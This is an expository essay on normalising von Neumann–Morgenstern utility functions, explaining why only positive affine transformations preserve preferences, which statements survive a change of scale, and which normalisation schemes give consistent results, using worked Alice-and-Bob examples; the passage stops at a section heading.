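# Normalising utility functions: what survives an affine change of scale, and what a normalisation adds

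## What utility numbers record about preferences

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice under risk, and some moral philosophers add them up across people to judge which policy is best for a group. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, since multiplying all of a person's numbers by 3 and then adding 7 to each gives a new list that describes the same preferences. Normalising a utility function means settling that convention by a rule, such as giving every person's worst option 0 and best option 1.

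Normalising puts two people's utility numbers on one scale. To explain what this achieves if anyone may relabel each person's numbers at will, we first need to establish what the numbers record about a single person.

### Outcomes, lotteries and mere order

An outcome is a way things may turn out for the person choosing, and need not be a sum of money. *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) uses a football match between Stanford and Cal, which has three possible outcomes: Stanford wins, Cal wins, or they tie. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If the two teams are equally likely to win and a tie is impossible, the match is the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0). With a different Stanford quarterback, it might be (5/9, 3/9, 1/9). The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries. If a fair coin decides which quarterback plays, the match is an even mixture of the two lotteries,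 and averaging their probabilities gives (19/36, 15/36, 2/36).

A preference compares two outcomes or lotteries. Someone who prefers A to B finds A more desirable, and someone who is indifferent finds each at least as desirable as the other. Many economists identify a preference with what the person would choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters when the options are strange. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone offered a lottery between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. Merely receiving the offer would change what that person believes about the world, so the choice might not reveal how they ranked the two beforehand. What someone "would choose" is therefore best read as shorthand for how they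 currently rank outcomes and lotteries.

The simplest kind of utility function, an ordinal one, represents only the order in which a person ranks the options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person can compare every pair and the comparisons are never circular. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices could never justify a utility function that represented more than order.

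Ordinal utilities record only the order of a person's preferences, which is not enough for decisions about risk. Suppose one lottery gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, so the second now looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this arithmetic to show why averages of ordinal utilities carry no information about which lottery a person prefers.

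### Representation by expected value

Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, in a book on game theory to which, Levin notes, they regarded it as something of a side matter. Their construction relies on expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

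EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A utility function represents a person's preferences by expected value if the person always ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. From here on, "utility function" means one of this kind, often called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Whose preferences have one? The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives four conditions, each of them a condition on preferences alone:

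- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in the person's eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking of A against B as it was.

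A further background assumption is that people care only about the final probabilities of the outcomes, so a two-stage lottery counts as the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. Given this assumption and the four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the four conditions. This does not imply that people consciously calculate expected utilities.

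Philosophers have questioned most of the conditions. Completeness is doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many people also say they would not accept any risk of death for any chance of winning $10, which conflicts with continuity. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

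The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence rules out this switch because, in each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function can therefore represent both choices by expected value. The discussion below concerns people who meet the conditions, whether or not rationality requires everyone to meet them.

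### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Suppose a person with such preferences faces finitely many outcomes and is not indifferent between all of them. Call one of the most preferred outcomes "best" and one of the least preferred "worst". For every outcome x, let m(x) be the probability at which the person finds a lottery that gives best with that probability, and worst otherwise, exactly as good as x for certain. Continuity guarantees that this probability exists, and independence guarantees that it is unique, because a person who prefers best to worst must also prefer a larger chance of best to a smaller one. The value of m is 1 for best and 0 for worst.

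The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show how preferences over gambles place options on a utility scale. A traveller likes Cardiff most and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. A traveller who would give up Bangkok for a very small chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, thinks Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam.

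Levin proves that a utility function exists by showing that these matching probabilities are one. If we replace each outcome in a lottery with the mixture of best and worst that the person finds equally good, then by independence the person finds the new lottery as good as the original. The new lottery is between best and worst alone, and its total chance of best is p₁m(x₁) + … + pₙm(xₙ), which is the expected value of m. The person therefore prefers whichever lottery has the larger expected value of m.

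Now let u be any utility function that represents these preferences by expected value. The person is indifferent between x and its matching lottery, so the two must have the same expected utility:

u(x) = m(x)·u(best) + (1 − m(x))·u(worst).

Rearranged, this gives

m(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

The left-hand side came from the person's preferences, with no mention of u. Any other function v that represents the same preferences must therefore produce the same m(x), and

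v(x) = v(worst) + m(x)·(v(best) − v(worst)).

Once someone has chosen numbers for best and worst, no freedom remains: the matching probabilities fix all the others. Putting the formula for m(x) into the one for v(x) yields v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where

a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a·u(worst).

If two functions represent the same preferences by expected value, each is a positive affine transformation of the other. This means that if one function is u, the other is au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The multiplier a is positive because both functions give the best outcome a higher number than the worst.

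The last step is to check that every such transformation is allowed. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so its expected value under au + b is a times its expected value under u, plus b. Since a is positive and the same a and b apply to every lottery, the ranking of lotteries stays the same. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function in Lean 4, a system in which a computer checks each step of the argument.

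Any two outcomes can serve as the reference outcomes, provided the person prefers one to the other. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves uniqueness on this basis, which also covers cases with no best or worst outcome. If the lower reference outcome has utility 0 and the higher has 1, the utility of an outcome z better than both comes from a lottery between z and the lower outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the higher one. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, z has utility 2, since half of 2 is 1. An outcome worse than both has a negative utility, which comes from a lottery between it and the higher outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the lower one.

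Temperature scales have the same structure. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, and the conversion rule, F = 1.8C + 32, is a positive affine transformation. The makers of each scale chose two conventional points, and the expansion of mercury in a tube determined the readings in between. A utility scale also requires two choices, a zero and a unit. In the holiday case, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have the utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, which are obtained by applying 4u + 1 to the first three.

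Two functions related in this way are versions of one utility function, and all the versions together form a utility class, written [u]. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this term to distinguish the class from any single function in it. A person's preferences over lotteries determine only the class. A normalisation is a rule for choosing a zero and a unit, which together pick out one function from the class.

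### Alice and Bob

The table shows two people's utilities for four options, P, Q, R and S, each of which leads to a definite outcome. The last row gives a second version of Bob's utilities, with each original value u replaced by 3u + 7.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Bob, after 3u + 7 | 13 | 7 | 37 | 19 |

Alice's row shows that she is indifferent between P and Q and between R and S, and that she prefers either P or Q to either R or S. Her preferences between lotteries over the four depend only on the total chance of getting P or Q.

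Bob likes R best (10) and Q least (0). His 4 for S means that he finds S just as good as a 40% chance of R and a 60% chance of Q, because 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. His 2 for P means that he finds P just as good as a 20% chance of R and an 80% chance of Q. His four numbers record nothing else about his preferences. Whether they also measure how well off each option would leave him is a separate question.

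The second version of Bob's numbers represents the same preferences. The 40% lottery now has an expected utility of 0.4 × 37 + 0.6 × 7 = 19, which is again the number for S, and the 20% lottery comes to 13, the number for P. Bob's other choices also stay the same. For example, if he can have either S for certain or a gamble with a 30% chance of R and a 70% chance of P, the gamble has the higher expected utility in both versions, by 4.4 to 4 on the old numbers and 20.2 to 19 on the new ones.

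Squaring Bob's numbers gives 4, 0, 100 and 16. The order is unchanged, so the squares would work as an ordinal utility function, but they represent a different attitude to risk. A person with these utilities would be indifferent between S and a gamble with a 16% chance of R and an 84% chance of Q. Unlike Bob, they would give up S if the gamble offered a 30% chance of R.

When a constant is added to a utility function, it must be added to the utility of every outcome, including getting nothing. The post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* shows how easy it is to miss one. Someone assigns 0 to no ice cream, 3 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and so prefers an even chance of chocolate or nothing, worth 4, to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to every outcome gives 4, 7 and 12, so the gamble is worth 8 and still beats vanilla. If no ice cream is left at 0, the gamble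 is worth only 6 and the preference seems to reverse. In Bob's case, Q has to move from 0 to 7. If Q stayed at 0, the 40% lottery would be worth 14.8 and no longer match S.

None of this makes Bob's numbers comparable with Alice's. Two travellers share a single utility class if both find Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the three cities may range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Alice's P and Bob's R both have the number 10 in the table because somebody chose a zero and a unit for each person. In the second version Bob's R has 37, although his preferences and Alice's are the same as before.

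## Which statements about utilities survive a change of scale

In the first row of Bob's numbers, S has twice the utility of P, 4 against 2. In the second row, which describes the same preferences, the figures are 19 and 13. The claim that Bob finds S twice as good as P therefore reflects the choice of numbers, not his preferences. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent things such as weight, loudness or preference, has a test for distinguishing such claims from those that do describe him.

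### The invariance criterion

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, classify scales by how much of the numbering is arbitrary. Nothing is arbitrary in a count of the people in a room. For weight, the unit is arbitrary, so "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a unit, but the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's is the same in pounds and in kilograms. On an ordinary thermometer, both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Such scales are called interval scales, and the chapter's examples include calendar dates, positions along a line and "cardinal utility", the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed.

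A scale's permitted transformations are the changes to its numbers that preserve what the scale represents. The uniqueness proof showed that, for utilities, these are exactly the positive affine transformations. Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers in it.

Temperature illustrates the definition. If yesterday's maximum was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, today's is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Suppose instead that the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this is also true in Celsius, where the readings are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.22. Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the claim that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's would make it plainly true, but it would then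 partly be a claim about a convention, since no meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit is the correct scale and Celsius is not.

The table applies the test to Bob.

| Claim | First numbers | After 3u + 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is better than S | 10 > 4 | 37 > 19 | survives |
| The step from S to R is bigger than the step from P to S | 6 > 2 | 18 > 6 | survives |
| Going from P to R gains four times as much as going from P to S | 8/2 = 4 | 24/6 = 4 | survives |
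| S is twice as good as P | 4/2 = 2 | 19/13 ≈ 1.46 | fails |
| R is better than S by 6 | 6 | 18 | fails |
| Q is worth 0 | 0 | 7 | fails |
| P's and Q's utilities add up to less than S's | 2 < 4 | 20 > 19 | fails |
| Double S's utility is less than R's | 8 < 10 | 38 > 37 | fails |

Signs fail too. Subtracting 5 from Bob's first numbers turns S's 4 into −1, though S has become no worse in his eyes.

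A statement about utilities does not survive if even one change of scale alters whether it is true. Showing that a statement survives therefore means checking every change of scale, which takes a line of algebra. Replacing u by au + b, with a > 0, turns the difference u(x) − u(y) into a(u(x) − u(y)), because the two b's cancel. The order of two differences therefore stays the same, and so does their ratio, because the a's cancel.

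The ratio of 4 in the table also reflects what Bob would choose. He is indifferent between S for certain and a one-quarter chance of R with a three-quarters chance of P, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The statement "S is twice as good as P" implicitly uses Q as the zero, and it becomes sound once Q is named. S is twice as far above Q as P is, by 4 to 2 in the first row and 12 to 6 in the second.

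Suppose someone's utilities for $100, $200 and $300 are 1, 2 and 3. The two $100 steps add equal utility, which means that the person is indifferent between $200 and an even chance of $100 or $300. This remains true after any positive affine change of scale. The utilities are also proportional to the sums of money, but only on some scales. Adding 1 to each utility gives 2, 3 and 4, which are not proportional to the sums.

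### How much information is left

A list of utilities for n outcomes contains n numbers, but two of them are set by convention. If we set two reference outcomes at 0 and 1, preferences fix the other n − 2 numbers. Any quantity that is the same on every scale can be computed from those n − 2 numbers, because its value on this scale is its value on all of them.

Bob has four outcomes, so once the utilities of two are fixed, two numbers are enough to describe the rest. With Q at 0 and R at 1, they are 0.2 for P and 0.4 for S. The ratio of 4 from the table equals (1 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0.2). With P at 0 and S at 1, the two numbers would be −1 for Q and 4 for R, which carry the same information.

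With three outcomes, their order and one number survive a change of scale. For the traveller, these are the order of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff and the value of three quarters for Bangkok. With two outcomes, only the order survives. If someone prefers tea to coffee and has no other outcome to compare them with, there is no strength of preference for a utility function to represent.

### Utility as a data type

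*Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous nyan_sandwich, arrives at similar restrictions by treating utility as a data type in programming. It defines utility by five conditions: a utility is a single real number; each outcome has one; the utility of a lottery is its expected utility; the action with the highest utility is preferred; and "No other operations are defined." We may compare utilities and take their expectations, but anything else is a type error, meaning an operation applied to data that does not support it. A compiler would catch such an error in code, but someone working with pen and paper gets no warning.

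On this view, saying that a day as a whale has a utility of 10.3 is meaningless without a reference outcome and a unit. The post uses a normal day as the reference and the improvement that a tasty sandwich makes to a normal day as the unit. A day as a whale might then be 500 sandwiches better than a normal day, which means that the person is indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a normal day with a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a whale. It does not mean that anyone would want 500 sandwiches. Using the whale day as the reference instead would give a normal day a utility of −500 without making it any less pleasant.

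The post argues that utility is a useful concept, even though it is defined by gambles and used only to choose between them, because some choices constrain others. Suppose the same person is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun on a day that would otherwise be rainy. Their first two answers then imply that certain sun is worth as much as a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale, without anyone having to ask about that trade.

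*Pinpointing Utility* also recommends setting the best available option to 1 and the worst to 0. In its example, a choice between three horrible fates, the middle one gets 0.999. Someone facing them needs no separate notion of awfulness, because the decision has the same form as choosing between two good sandwiches and a handful of dirt. The post calls numbers on this scale "dimensionless", like the pure ratios engineers use. A commenter objected that the numbers still had a unit, a gap between two of the fates, which the author had left unwritten. Another pointed out that 0.999 depends on all three fates. Likewise, Bob's value for S is 0.4 when Q and R set the scale, but 0.25 when P and R do.

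The post's author found it confusing to think of many functions that disagree about the numbers, and preferred to think of utility as a space in which one can measure distances. A mathematically trained commenter replied that in mathematical usage, "utility function" refers to a whole equivalence class of functions on outcomes (a utility class), not to a single function. To test the talk of distances, the commenter gave heads and tails utilities of 2 and 1 in one function and 3 and 2 in another, and asked what the distance was. The author granted that there is no relative distance with only two points. Both descriptions allow the same numbers, but the mathematical one makes it harder to forget that a distance has to be measured against another distance.

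The fifth condition is stricter than Suppes and Zinnes's definition because it forbids operations rather than judging whole statements. Read literally, it would rule out dividing one difference by another, which the post itself relies on. Suppes and Zinnes discuss and reject a similar view, which they attribute to the psychologist Weitzenhoffer, that a meaningful statement may use only mathematical operations that correspond to known physical ones. For utilities, little is lost by following the stricter rule, because any surviving claim about a ratio of differences can be rewritten as an indifference between lotteries, as with Bob's one-quarter chance of R. The condition is better read as advice to rewrite such claims this way.

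### Which sums make sense

People often speak of "utils", as in an evening worth 50 utils. *Terminology suggestion*, a LessWrong post from May 2013, argues that the word makes utility sound like an amount of something that can be added or doubled. It proposes "degrees utility" instead, on the grounds that people who use Celsius or Fahrenheit every day know not to add two temperatures.

One commenter objected to the proposal on the grounds that people do sometimes call 80 °C twice as hot as 40 °C. Another did not want LessWrong's vocabulary to drift further from that of academic decision theory. A third said that any two readings in degrees Fahrenheit are comparable, so "degrees utility" would wrongly suggest that different people's utilities are too. The proposal's author accepted that this was a defect but thought "utils" had it too.

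The longest dispute began when a commenter said that adding utilities is a totally routine operation and pointed to the formula for expected utility, which has plus signs in it. The author's reply was that the things being added there are utilities multiplied by probabilities, and that the probabilities add up to 1. This condition is what makes the formula work. Take any weighted sum of utilities, w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ), and write W for the total of the weights. Replacing u by au + b gives

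a(w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ)) + bW.

If W is 1, the sum is multiplied by a and then b is added, just as for a utility. If W is 0, b cancels and the sum is only multiplied by a, just as for a difference between two utilities. For any other value of W, the sum changes in neither of these ways.

By the same formula, a claim that one weighted sum is larger than another survives a change of zero point if both sides have the same total weight, because the change adds the same amount to each. If the totals differ, a large enough positive or negative b can make either side the larger. *Terminology suggestion* uses a case of this kind. If two outcomes have utilities 1 and 2, three times the first is more than the second. Subtracting 2 from both gives −1 and 0, and three times the first is now less than the second.

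By this rule, the average of two utilities is itself a utility, and so is twice one utility minus another. For example, twice Bob's utility for S minus his utility for P is 6 in the first row and 25 in the second, and 25 is 3 × 6 + 7. This is the utility of an outcome as far above S as S is above P. The sum of two utilities is not a utility, but we can still compare it with another sum of two utilities. Bob's utilities for P and R add up to more than his utilities for Q and S in both rows, 12 against 4 in the first and 50 against 26 in the second, so he prefers an even chance of P or R to an even chance of Q or S.

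In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February, because the weights in each mean add up to 1. The same claim about the monthly totals would not be meaningful, because January has 31 readings and February has 28 or 29. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether addition is allowed on an interval scale depends on the entire statement in which it occurs.

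Weights also explain the ice-cream puzzle, in which adding 4 to the utilities of vanilla and chocolate seemed to reverse a preference for an even chance of chocolate. The faulty calculation compares half of chocolate's utility, with a total weight of 1/2, to all of vanilla's, with a total weight of 1. Adding b to both flavours therefore raises the first side by only b/2, giving 4 + b/2 against 3 + b, and the apparent preference reverses once b exceeds 2. The calculation omits the other half of the weight, which belongs to the outcome of getting no ice cream. This omission made no difference before the shift only because that outcome's utility was 0.

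A commenter on *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* proposed assigning the missing half of the probability to vanilla, assuming that the two flavours were the only outcomes. The total probabilities then match and the preference survives the change of scale, but this is a different gamble because it always gives ice cream. Another commenter recommended considering three outcomes before trusting one's intuition about utilities. Here, going from nothing to chocolate is about 2.67 times as good as going from nothing to vanilla, whether the utilities of nothing, vanilla and chocolate are 0, 3 and 8 or 4, 7 and 12.

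Near the end of the exchange, the defender of adding utilities suggested that people who add them usually have differences in mind, such as how much better it is to have a banana than not to have one. The proposal's author agreed that differences can be added. Similarly, adding three o'clock to four o'clock is meaningless, but three hours plus four hours is seven hours, and there is a moment halfway between three o'clock and four o'clock.

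Even a legitimate sum of utility differences may not answer the question someone has in mind. Utilities belong to whole outcomes, as *Pinpointing Utility* stresses, so the gain from a sandwich plus the gain from sunshine need not equal the gain from having both, for example if the person hates eating outdoors. The gains add up exactly when the person is indifferent between two lotteries: one with even chances of sun with a sandwich or neither, and one with even chances of sun alone or a sandwich alone. The weights in each lottery sum to 1, so the claim that the gains add up is meaningful, but it will be false for some people.

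### Whether surviving is enough

Suppes and Zinnes acknowledge in a footnote that their definition may state only a necessary condition for meaningfulness. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also require a statement to remain true when the coordinate system moves at a constant velocity.

It is easy to construct a claim about utilities that passes the test but conveys almost no information. One example is the claim that some version of Bob's utility function gives S exactly twice the number it gives P. Its truth does not depend on which version we start from, so it is meaningful by the definition. But a suitable choice of zero would make it true of anyone who prefers S to P, however slightly, so the doubling adds nothing to the preference.

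Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, makes a related point with a joke about bookkeeping. Multiplying two debts, as negative numbers, gives a credit, which is correct arithmetic but no guide to managing money. He recommends stating what the numbers are meant to encode, in non-numerical terms where possible. Preferences over lotteries meet this demand well, because each of Bob's numbers that survives a change of scale corresponds to a gamble he would find exactly as good as something else. But if going from P to R gains Bob four times as much utility as going from P to S, that describes his preferences over gambles and leaves open whether going to R would do him four times as much good.

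### Who decides which transformations are permitted

The criterion takes the set of permitted transformations as given. A different set gives different verdicts, so it matters where the set comes from.

For a given kind of evidence, a theorem determines which transformations are permitted. If the numbers only have to reproduce Bob's ranking of the outcomes, every increasing transformation is permitted, including the squaring that turned his numbers into 4, 0, 100 and 16. After squaring, going from P to R gains 96 and going from P to S gains 12. The ratio of these gains is now 8, so the claim that it is 4 does not hold under every permitted transformation.

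Suppose instead that the numbers have to reproduce only the order of the differences between items, with no lotteries involved. Suppes and Zinnes give an example with three items valued at 1, 1.5 and 3. The third could have any value above 2 without changing which differences are larger, so the order of the differences doesn't determine their ratio. The allowed transformations narrow to the positive affine ones, and ratios of differences become meaningful, only when the numbers have to rank lotteries by expected value.

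The theorist chooses what the numbers have to reproduce. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their permitted transformations. The subject has since reached economics. *Meaningfulness and Invariance* (Narens and Luce, 2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists both Stevens's paper and Suppes and Zinnes's chapter among its references. According to Rizza, the philosopher Philippi complained in 2021 that such classifications force scientists to fit their measurements into a grid, even when their evidence supports a different set of transformations. Philippi's example was the set of smooth increasing functions that never curve upwards. This set contains the square root but not squaring, so a permitted change of numbers cannot always be undone by another permitted change.

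Rizza replies that measurement theory imposes no such grid. A researcher may use an unusual set of transformations, and measurement theorists have studied sets like Philippi's. The theorems show what else a choice of transformations commits the researcher to. One theorem, by Alper and Narens, concerns quantities that form a continuum on which no point is special. It shows that if a finite number of choices settles the scale, two are always enough, and they correspond intuitively to a zero and a unit.

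Evidence can also change which transformations we take to be permitted. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe how this happened in physics. In Newtonian mechanics, the distance between two simultaneous events and the time between any two events each stay the same under every permitted change of coordinates. In special relativity neither does, and only a particular combination of distance and time stays the same.

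A more technical disagreement concerns what the transformations act on. So far they have acted on numbers, but they can also act on the things measured. Roberts (2022), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that we must then consider endomorphisms as well as automorphisms. Both map a collection of things into itself and preserve the relations between them, but only an automorphism has to cover the whole collection.

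The choice of test matters for someone like Bob, who has a best outcome, R, and a worst outcome, Q. An automorphism preserves his preferences and all mixtures and reaches every level of his ranking, so it must leave the top, the bottom and everything in between where they are. "S is twice as good as P", measured from the bottom of his scale, therefore passes the test that uses only automorphisms. The wider test also allows mappings that don't reach every level, such as the one that takes each lottery to an even mixture of itself and R. This mapping preserves Bob's ranking and all mixtures but reaches only the top half of the scale. With Q at 0 and R at 1, it moves S from 0.4 to 0.7 and P from 0.2 to 0.6, so S no longer has twice P's number. The claim passes the wider test only if it names Q. The mapping then applies to Q as well, moving it to 0.5, and S is still twice as far above Q as P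 is.

Saying without qualification that S is twice as good as P requires a zero for Bob's scale that is not a convention. Temperature gained such a zero when physicists discovered absolute zero, and it then made sense to call one body twice as hot as another. A commenter on *Terminology suggestion* notes that decision theorists have constructed utility functions in which only the unit is arbitrary. For Bob, a natural zero might be the point at which his life is neither good nor bad for him. His preferences over P, Q, R, S and their lotteries do not locate that point, so the evidence would have to come from something else about him.

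## Which normalisations give the same result for every version of a utility function

Normalisation rules usually use statistics of the utility numbers, such as their maximum, average or spread. If a rule gives different results for Bob's two lists, (2, 0, 10, 4) and (13, 7, 37, 19), its output depends on our arbitrary choice of list. We can use two short equations to check whether a rule has this dependence.

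### The conditions on the zero and the unit

Every normalisation replaces u by

N(u) = (u − m(u)) / s(u),

where m(u) is the number that becomes the new zero and s(u), which must be positive, is the size of the new unit. In range normalisation, m(u) is the utility of the worst option and s(u) is the gap between the worst and the best. (The m(x) in the earlier uniqueness proof was something else, a probability belonging to one outcome.) The formula leaves no normalisation out. Any version of u is a positive multiple of u plus a constant, and we can always rewrite this as subtracting one number and dividing by another.

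N gives the same result for u and au + b, whatever the positive number a and the number b, exactly when

s(au + b) = a·s(u) and m(au + b) = a·m(u) + b.

Suppose we multiply every utility by a positive constant a and then add a constant b. For a normalisation to give the same result as before, its unit must be multiplied by a and unaffected by b. Its zero point must change in the same way as an outcome's utility, from z to az + b.

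Suppose first that both equations hold. Then

N(au + b) = (au + b − a·m(u) − b) / (a·s(u)) = (u − m(u)) / s(u) = N(u).

Now suppose instead that N(au + b) = N(u), and take two outcomes x and y between which the person is not indifferent. Under N(u) they differ by (u(x) − u(y)) / s(u), because m(u) cancels. Under N(au + b) they differ by a(u(x) − u(y)) / s(au + b). The two differences are equal and not zero, so s(au + b) = a·s(u). Using this, the equality of N(au + b) and N(u) at x becomes

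(au(x) + b − m(au + b)) / (a·s(u)) = (u(x) − m(u)) / s(u).

Multiplying both sides by a·s(u) and cancelling au(x) leaves m(au + b) = a·m(u) + b.

The table applies seven schemes to both versions of Bob's utilities and gives the result for P.

| Scheme | New zero | Unit | P, from 2, 0, 10, 4 | P, from 13, 7, 37, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | worst option | best minus worst | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | mean | standard deviation | −0.53 | −0.53 |
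| Mean absolute difference | mean | average gap between two options | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Two named outcomes | Q | S minus Q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divide by the maximum | unchanged | largest number | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Divide by the sum | unchanged | sum of the numbers | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Divide by the root of summed squares | unchanged | square root of the sum of squares | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The first four schemes pass for every utility function that is not constant, provided the person prefers the upper named outcome to the lower one. Their units depend only on gaps between utilities, which a change of scale multiplies by a, and their zeros move with the scale. The last three schemes fail both conditions. They leave the zero at 0 when it should move to 7, and the added constant makes their units larger.

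*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper on putting several people's utilities or several moral theories on one scale, discusses other units that pass. Examples are the gap between the best option and the mean, the gap between the mean and the worst option, and the average distance from the median. The paper favours giving every function the same variance. This requires dividing by the standard deviation, not the variance, because rescaling a function by a factor of a multiplies its variance by a². The gaps between Bob's utilities are three times as large on his second numbers as on his first, but his variance is nine times as large, 126 instead of 14.

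### Dividing by the maximum and adding

The failure matters when someone adds the results. The table shows the sums of Alice's and Bob's utilities after dividing each person's utilities by their maximum, first with Alice's original numbers and then with 30 added to each of hers.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, from 2, 0, 10, 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Alice, from 10, 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
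| Total | **1.2** | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Alice, from 40, 40, 30, 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total with Bob | 1.2 | 1 | **1.75** | 1.15 |

P wins by 1.2 to 1.0 with the first version of Alice's utilities, but R wins by 1.75 to 1.2 with the second, although neither person's preferences have changed. Adding 30 shrank the gap between Alice's P and R from 1 to 0.25, so Bob's preference for R now outweighs her preference for P. A larger constant would shrink the gap further, so whoever writes down Alice's numbers can make her preferences count for almost nothing. Range normalisation turns both of her lists into 1, 1, 0, 0.

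Dividing by the maximum can even reverse one person's preferences. If we write Alice's utilities as −10, −10, −20, −20, the maximum is −10. Dividing by it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, which wrongly ranks R and S above the other two options.

The other two failing schemes also give different results for different versions of Alice's utilities. When we divide by the sum, P and R tie on her first numbers, and R wins by 0.84 to 0.41 on her second. When we divide by the square root of the sum of squares, R beats P by 0.91 to 0.89 on her first numbers, but P wins by 0.68 to 0.41 if we subtract 5 from each of those numbers. That subtraction also makes her utilities add up to 0, so we can't divide by their sum.

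All three schemes are in everyday use. Engineers and planners who score alternatives on several criteria, such as cost and weight, must put the criteria on one scale before combining them. Mukhametzyanov's *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization of Multidimensional Data* names five linear methods that most authors in this field rely on. Three of them are the failing schemes above. The two that pass are range normalisation and a method that gives the best option a score of 1 and lowers every other option's score from 1 by its share of the total shortfall from the best.

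In *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, Opricovic and Tzeng (2004) say that the result of a multi-criteria decision-making (MCDM) method should not depend on whether temperature is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and they compare two techniques on this point. VIKOR divides each option's shortfall from the best value by the range, so its normalised values are the same in either unit. TOPSIS divides by the root of summed squares, so its normalised values stay the same only if the conversion adds no constant, as with metres and kilometres.

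A later form of TOPSIS divides by the range but subtracts nothing. Opricovic and Tzeng state that its normalised values do not depend on the unit of measurement either, which is not quite right. For Bob's P it gives 0.2 from the first list and 0.43 from the second. The two lists give values that differ by 7/30 for every option, because the unit meets its condition but the zero does not. This does not affect the results of TOPSIS, which uses only distances from the best and worst values, so the constant cancels. Nor does it affect comparisons between options when people's normalised utilities are added, since every option's total rises by the same amount.

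### A zero tied to an outcome

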